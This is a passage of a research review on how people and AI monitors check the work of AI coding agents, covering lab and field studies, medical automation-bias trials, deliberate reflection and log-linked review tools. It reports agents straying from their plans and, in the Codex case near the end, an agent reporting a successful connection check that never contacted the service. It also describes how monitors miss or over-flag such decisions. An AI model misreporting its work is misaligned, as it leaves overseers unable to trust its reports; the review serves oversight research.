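| Treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Never wrote the non-fiction books to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Read the old reviews but did not use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The second and third errors began with faulty prompts, and the agent made the other two itself. The graph helped most when the error appeared as a missing or misdirected branch. It helped little with the fictional place, because every step in that run was in order and only the content of one was wrong. This may explain why a diagram worked well here but badly in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, where many errors were inside steps that looked sensible from outside.

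Participants also did better when they compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt. They judged correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, but in only 1 of the 10 where they looked only at the output and in neither of the two where they looked only at the graph. One participant who had wrongly approved the CV task explained that there were three CVs and three entries in the final sheet, "so I assumed it worked".

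Every run in the experiment contained an error, so a participant who rejected every run would have had a perfect success rate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the graph made people better at telling good runs from bad ones or only more suspicious.

### How developers review agents at work

Laboratory participants know that someone is testing them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise agents in their jobs. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, and they had developed shortcuts for the review:

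- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it then did.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed outputs, explanations and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject.

Each shortcut saves a lot of time and often works. The first is risky because agents often depart from their plans, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. The second fails when a test does not cover the fault, as with the silent defects. The third catches only errors that are visible at a glance. One developer described reading the agent's closing summary and checking that it had done "the right thing based on what it said", which tests whether the summary is consistent but not whether it is true.

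The last shortcut protects people least where they most need help. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

Another developer, by contrast, read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system. Several reviewed prototypes much less strictly than production code, which is a reasonable way to divide limited time. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, so the interviews provide little evidence about how people review a run of several hours.

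Observing developers gives a somewhat different picture from interviewing them. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), researchers watched developers work with an agent on software tasks. The developers followed the agent live for 95% of the responses that changed code. They looked at the line-by-line changes after 67% of these responses and reviewed the agent's explanation after 31%. The observer's presence may have made them more attentive. But if developers often skip the explanation, it cannot be the main thing that misleads them, at least on tasks short enough for them to read the code.

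### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical trials measure more directly how wrong but plausible advice affects experts, because the researchers control whether the advice is right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

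| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The differences are averages over all six cases, including three in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the reasoning score in those cases dropped by about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores of those who used it may therefore have dropped further.

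The trial compares wrong advice with mostly right advice, so it cannot show that physicians would have done better alone, though other research suggests they would. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. Right advice helped them a lot, so the overall value of such a tool depends heavily on how often it errs.

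Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, another review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated system presented as AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The system gave a category rather than an argument, so even experts can be misled without fluent prose.

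In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, with the model's mistakes left in. The first kind gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second a ranked list of five possibilities, and the third step-by-step reasoning.

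| Output | Accuracy compared with no help | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists were no more likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis when it came with a detailed chain of reasoning than when it came as a bare answer. This suggests that a coherent account doesn't always make readers less critical. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning gave radiologists something to check.

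Their results leave room for doubt, though, because part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. GPT-4 also made mistakes on different cases depending on the format, and radiologists might have made the mistakes in the ranked lists even without the model's advice.

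*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers from a model removed much of the benefit less experienced physicians gained from its help. Here too, adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore the benefit.

A radiologist can check each step of an argument against the scan, which stays on the screen throughout. Someone reading an agent's self-report often has nothing independent to check it against unless they open the log or inspect the machine.

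### The experiment nobody has run

Together, these studies establish that people often accept wrong work from AI systems and feel sure about it, but not that the agent's summary causes this. A reviewer who misses the refund defect and approves the work has failed to find an error in front of them, so better tests would help. A better report would help a reviewer who approves the wrong-directory website because the agent's report describes a finished repository, since that reviewer has adopted its mistaken belief.

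To tell them apart, researchers would have to show people the same long run with different summaries. No published experiment appears to have done this. Wu and colleagues kept the run and the agent's message the same but added a graph. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a new summary along with check marks, highlights and links, so the summary's separate effect is unknown. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) varied the explanations that accompanied AI-proposed code. The explanations influenced whether reviewers engaged with the AI's reasoning, but reviewers mostly justified their decisions by how readable and correct the code seemed. Only 3.4% of the reasons they gave mentioned the AI. However, these reviewers judged code changes, not a long run with a mistake in the middle.

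Developers normally attach a description when they propose a change to shared code. What these descriptions do is a fairly new question, even for work by human programmers. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) note in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* that nobody had systematically investigated it. They found that changes were most likely to be accepted when the description stated what kind of feedback the author wanted. This is a correlation, and authors who write careful descriptions may also write better code.

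The closest study to the missing experiment used language models as reviewers. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge whether patches by coding agents solved the reported problem. For patches by 21 agents on 100 tasks, Li randomly varied whether the judge also saw the agent's final message. Seeing the message did not make any of the three judges more likely to accept a failed patch.

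This is a clean negative result, but it may not carry over to people. A model reads the whole patch every time, while a person in a hurry may read only the message. The judges also often accepted failed patches without any message. In Li's main comparison of 35 agents, two judges accepted about 66% of the median agent's failed patches and the third accepted 40%. They accepted failed patches more often when the agent was more capable, even on the same tasks. The gap between the more and less capable halves of the agents was 21 to 26 percentage points. Wrong code by a strong agent may look convincing enough that a confident message adds little.

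An experiment could give human reviewers the same finished runs, some sound and some containing an early error, but vary the report that comes with them. One group might get a report that tells a smooth story, a second might get one with the same facts plus the failed attempts and untested assumptions, and a third might get no report. All three groups would have the same files and log. The experiment would need the sound runs because without them, a report that made people reject everything would look like a success.

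Such a study would also have to be larger than the existing ones. If a smooth report lowered the rate at which reviewers detect errors from 60% to 40%, researchers would need about 95 independent judgements of flawed runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 per display, from 12 people.

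## Forced reconsideration and other aids for reviewers

*Forced reconsideration* is any procedure that makes a person or model re-examine a conclusion before it becomes final. Most of the evidence on how well it works for people comes from medicine. Teachers and hospitals have tried many versions, and extra thinking alone has done little. Some versions only give the doctor more time to think, and some prescribe what to think about. Others change when the doctor sees a colleague's opinion, or what evidence comes with it.

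### A second look at the same case

In an experiment in Hamilton, Canada, 47 medical residents diagnosed 16 written cases under time pressure, then went through them again with instructions to reconsider every diagnosis carefully. They changed 60 of 745 diagnoses (8%), and their average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. They spent 97 seconds per case the first time and 17 the second.

The residents had some idea of where they had gone wrong. The diagnoses they changed had initially scored 0.64 on average, compared with 1.25 for those they kept. But they kept 130 of the 158 diagnoses that were completely wrong. Half of the residents could reread the whole case, while the others saw only the main complaint and a photograph. Those with the whole case changed more diagnoses but were no more accurate.

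Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, tested a much more demanding intervention. They gave 186 students in Dublin four cases each. A control group wrote down only a first impression. The other students wrote a first diagnosis, listed the evidence for and against it, did the same for two or six alternatives, and chose a final diagnosis.

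| Group | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The differences in final accuracy were not significant. Students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. They changed 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right ones to wrong ones, a split that chance could easily produce. By the formula for a second look, changing answers at these rates raises accuracy only for people who start below roughly 40%, and these students started at 47%.

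The last column of the table shows that in almost three cases out of ten, a student wrote down the correct diagnosis and then chose a different one. Lambe and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list has more chances to include the right answer, so the column does not show that reflection improved anyone's ideas. It does show that many students had enough alternatives but lacked a way to tell which was right. Asking for six alternatives instead of two did not help them choose, and students asked for six came up with only three on average.

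### Structured reflection

The student trial used a form of *deliberate reflection*, a procedure that Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues developed. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, describe the full version:

1. Read the case and give a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that count against it.
4. List the findings that should be there if the diagnosis is right but are absent.
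5. Name an alternative and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, then do the same for a third diagnosis.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

Step 4 is the least obvious. A careful reader may come across a written finding that contradicts a diagnosis, but will notice a missing finding only by looking for it.

According to Kuhn and colleagues, two reviews ranked deliberate reflection among the most effective ways to improve diagnosis. The favourable trials mostly involved qualified doctors and hard or misleading cases. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 residents in Rotterdam first judged six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight others, four of which resembled the earlier ones but had different causes, and finally diagnosed those four again by reflection. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan,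 Brooks and colleagues, 2020) reports that reflection counteracted the errors that the earlier cases had induced. The design favours reflection, though, because residents reconsidered only the four cases they were most likely to have got wrong, so they had few right answers to change to wrong ones.

In another of Mamede's experiments, conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but students less accurate. Hartigan and colleagues suggest that reflection works only for people who already know enough. This fits the knowledge account of premature closure, since someone who can't tell two diseases apart gains little from listing the findings of each. Hartigan and colleagues also point out that residents may have benefited from the extra time rather than from reduced bias.

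In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues tried to find out which part of the procedure makes it effective. They recruited 167 physicians in Bern who had just sat the Swiss internal medicine exam and gave them eight difficult cases. Everyone diagnosed each case quickly and then returned to it, but the instructions for the second look varied.

| Instruction for the second look | First score (out of 1) | Final score | Time for the second look |
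|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 seconds |
| List evidence for the diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 seconds |
| List evidence against it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 seconds |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 seconds |
| **All physicians** | **0.22** | **0.26** | **108 seconds** |

The overall gain was significant, but the differences between the groups were not. If doctors mainly went wrong by ignoring contrary evidence, looking for it should have helped most, but it didn't. Perhaps any reason to reread the case is enough to reveal an overlooked finding. Mamede and colleagues cite in support an earlier study of heart examinations, in which doctors gained from reflection only if they could go back to the patient's findings.

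A gain of 0.04 means one more correct diagnosis in every 25 cases, for about 45 minutes of a physician's time. In earlier studies of complex cases, the full procedure raised accuracy by 40% or more in relative terms, compared with about 20% here. But it took five to seven minutes per case, which Mamede and colleagues consider too long for everyday practice.

In *The use of deliberate reflection to reduce confirmation bias* (2022), orthopaedic residents in Brazil solved eight written cases. Each case came with another doctor's referral diagnosis, which was sometimes wrong, so the residents were in a position similar to that of someone reviewing an agent's work. *From Classroom to Clinic* (Rosen, Kartik and Vella-Baldacchino, 2025) gives the figures for the trial's 79 residents. Those who reflected confirmed a misleading referral 17.6% of the time, compared with 25.9% for the control group.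 They were also more accurate when the referral was right (62.0% against 49.1%), so reflection had not just made them suspicious of every referral.

Yet they were no more accurate than the control group on the cases with a wrong referral. They rejected more wrong diagnoses but did not find more right ones. That is a poor result for a doctor, who has to treat the patient. It would be more useful for a person reviewing an agent's work, who can often send the work back without correcting it.

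Trials with real patients are rare and small. *Diagnostic Reboot* describes a hospital ward where residents had to rethink any diagnosis that was still uncertain after 24 hours. The rethink took 21 minutes on average and changed the leading diagnosis in six of seven patients. The leading diagnosis also changed in 13 of 25 patients in an earlier period without the procedure, so the difference could be chance. The number of changes also does not show how many were correct.

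### Bias training and checklists

A hospital can teach people about anchoring, premature closure and other biases, in the hope that they will notice these in themselves, instead of making them reconsider each case. The studies that Hartigan and colleagues reviewed suggest that people learn the terms from such courses more than they learn to catch their own biases. A long course for residents improved their recognition of biases, but nobody checked whether it reduced their errors. Family-medicine residents who attended a workshop became no better at noticing their own risk of bias with patients. Students trained to watch for situations where errors are likely made as many diagnostic mistakes as before.

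In one exception, mental health professionals who learned about specific errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children then made fewer errors on written cases. The cases were designed to test for those same errors, which probably helped, but the result also suggests that narrow training works better than general warnings. Telling doctors to slow down had no effect on accuracy in several trials.

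Whether a checklist helps depends on what it contains. One meant to expose biases in reading electrocardiograms did not reduce errors overall, but a surgical safety checklist reduced complications and deaths in hospital. A surgical team can answer "Have we counted the sponges?" by checking what it has done, whereas answering "Could I be anchoring?" requires people to judge their own thinking.

Applying a formal list of criteria does not always change people's minds either. In *Operational criteria application does not change clinicians’ opinion on the diagnosis*, psychiatry trainees in Rio de Janeiro applied official diagnostic criteria to patients they had already diagnosed and kept their original opinions, possibly because the criteria covered symptoms they had already considered.

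*Development and validation of a checklist* describes a checklist for people who review radiotherapy plans generated by software, a job quite similar to reviewing an agent's work. Users of the first version complained that it repeated what they already did. The developers rebuilt it around the specific errors the software could make, which they took from an earlier analysis of how the process might fail. A checklist for coding agents could likewise start from annotated failures. For example, "Confirm which directory the files are in" would be a better item than "Check for unverified assumptions".

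### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer can also form an opinion before meeting anyone else's. Research on AI interfaces calls this *cognitive forcing*. (In medicine the same phrase usually means training clinicians to spot error-prone situations.)

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of forced reconsideration with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some had to click to request it. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away.

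Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. These designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. An employer who introduced such a step might therefore find that reviewers try to avoid it, and that it helps those who rely most on the agent least. The task was also short and simple. A person can pick an ingredient in seconds, but a reviewer who had to build a whole website before seeing the agent's version would no longer need the agent.

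Forensic scientists have a less laborious variant called *sequential unmasking*, in which an examiner writes down one early reading of the evidence instead of repeating the whole job. With a DNA sample from a crime scene, the examiner records what the sample shows, including which parts are too faint or mixed to interpret, before seeing the suspect's profile. In some versions the examiner may still revise the first reading, but the record shows that the change came after the suspect's data.

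The order matters because a mixed sample leaves room for judgement. An examiner who already has the suspect's profile may treat a faint mark that fits it as real and a faint mark that doesn't as noise. Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave 17 DNA analysts a mixture from a real rape case but no background on the case. The original analysts, who knew that another man had implicated the suspect, had concluded that the suspect could not be excluded. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four called the sample inconclusive. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between laboratories may account for some of the gap. But the 17 also disagreed among themselves, which confirms that the sample was open to interpretation.

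Sequential unmasking takes less thinking time than deliberate reflection but needs more organisation. Someone other than the examiner has to decide what to withhold and when to release it, and the examiner needs some background information to do the work. In a related medical practice, a second radiologist reads a mammogram independently. Hartigan and colleagues cite a study in which these second readings modestly increased the number of cancers found but required a second specialist's time.

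An agent's self-report is the equivalent of the suspect's profile. Before opening the report, a reviewer could read the task and write down what must be true of a correct result and how to test it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that many people who missed silent defects had never tested anything specific to the requirements. Writing the tests first might help, though nobody has tried it with reviewers of long agent runs.

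### Linking decisions to the log

All of these procedures leave the reviewer with the same evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system that changes what the reviewer sees. The system aims to pick out the *consequential decisions* in a run, meaning choices the user would want to confirm, and to attach the log entries behind each one.

A program cuts the log into pieces of evidence and records where each came from. It then groups the pieces into units that contain a demand, an action and a response, such as a request to tidy up, a command that deletes files, and the result. Finally, it sorts the units by the part of the task they belong to. These steps use no language model, so they cannot add made-up evidence. A language model acting as monitor then reads the organised log and identifies the decision that most needs the user's attention.

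Each item here leads back to the original record, whereas the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested relied on the agent's own account and made people more confident without helping them catch more errors. The monitor can still misunderstand what it reads.

In one test, Sun and colleagues took 100 real sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. They cut off each session before the objection and asked eight models to find the decision that provoked it. The models cited at least one of the correct log entries in 34% to 55% of sessions with the raw log, and in 37% to 61% with the organised log. All eight models did better with the organised log, by 3 to 12 percentage points.

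The models were told that every one of those sessions contained such a decision. In a separate test, three of them had to say whether each of 100 sessions contained one, and 50 did.

| Monitor | Flagged rightly, raw log | Flagged rightly, organised log | False alarms, raw log | False alarms, organised log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
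| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so its flags would be useless in practice. GLM-5.3 did best, but most of its alarms would still be false if consequential decisions were uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 sessions contained one, GLM-5.3 with the organised log would flag 54 of those and 144 of the other 900, so about one in four of its alarms would be justified. With the raw log, one in eight would be.

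Sun and colleagues also looked at why three of the monitors failed. Whenever one of them missed the decision in a real session, the relevant events had been in its input. The residents in Staal and colleagues' eye-tracking study likewise had the evidence but could not see what it meant, and better access to evidence does not help with that.

The system has also run inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on five research tasks based on documented failures. In one, the agent had to confirm that a program could reach an outside service. All four checks passed, but only because the program reused a stored reply and never contacted the service. The agent reported a successful check when it worked without the system, but with the system it looked up the source of the reply and told the user that the live connection was still untested. The agent disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the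 system and in none without it.

Each task ran only once in each condition. The system's instructions also told the agent to look for these kinds of problems, such as unequal comparisons and checks that cover too little, so a plain checklist with the same items might have done as well. The tests measured whether models can find and support a warning. None involved human reviewers, so they don't show whether a person who receives the warning makes a better decision.

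### What would have exposed the wrong directory

Nobody has tested these methods on the wrong-directory run, so what follows is inference, made with the answer already known.

Reconsidering the report would not have helped, because the list of finished pages was accurate and contained no contradiction. A reviewer who had to list alternatives might have thought of "the files are in the wrong place", but the students in Dublin show how easily people write down the right alternative and then pass over it, so the reviewer would still have needed something to test it against.

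A rule that stopped the agent after any failed command would probably have missed the error at step 2. In the exact command, which Zhao and colleagues reproduce, `dirname` extracts a folder's location from the result of a search for the repository. When the search finds nothing, `dirname` returns a single dot, which stands for the current directory, so `cd` runs without an error.

Running `pwd` would have printed `/app`, showing that the agent had not moved but not whether `/app` was itself the repository. `git rev-parse --show-toplevel` is a better check because it prints the top folder of the repository it is run in, or an error if it is run outside one. Since it always prints something, a blank result, like those from the Git commands at step 6, would have been a sign that the terminal was not showing its output properly.

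| Check | When | What has to be in view | What it would have shown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks Git for the repository's top folder | After step 2, before it writes any file | The machine | An error instead of a folder | One more step in a run of 23 |
| A monitor or person looks up the evidence for "the agent is in the repository" | Any time after step 2 | The log | A blank reply | Some minutes of reading, and alarms about harmless blanks |
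| The reviewer writes down "the site is committed on the branch main" and tests it with `git status` and `git log` | Test written before reading the report, run on delivery | The task and the machine | Git's error | A few minutes and some knowledge of Git |

The first of the three checks takes the least effort and is the only one certain to happen before the pages exist. It saves steps on average if a wrong belief would make the agent redo sixteen steps and the belief is wrong more than one time in sixteen. A failed task is worse for the user than a few wasted steps, so the check is worthwhile even when the belief is less likely to be wrong.

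The second applies step 4 of deliberate reflection to the log. A reader who asks what should be there will notice that Git printed no branch name at step 6. Looking only for error messages would turn up nothing before step 23. But commands often print nothing when they succeed, so people would soon learn to ignore a monitor that flagged every blank reply.

The third check is adapted from sequential unmasking. It comes late, but it works even if the agent and the monitor have both missed the error, and it doesn't depend on what the agent reports. Somebody would still have to trace the error back to step 2.

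Choosing the right check is much easier in hindsight. An agent cannot test every claim it makes. A workable rule might be to test a belief before building on it if many later steps will depend on it, a single command can settle it, and the only evidence so far is the absence of an error. The belief about the repository met all three conditions at step 2. Only a trial on successful and failed runs could measure how many harmless beliefs would also meet them, and so how much the rule would slow down a run that was going well.
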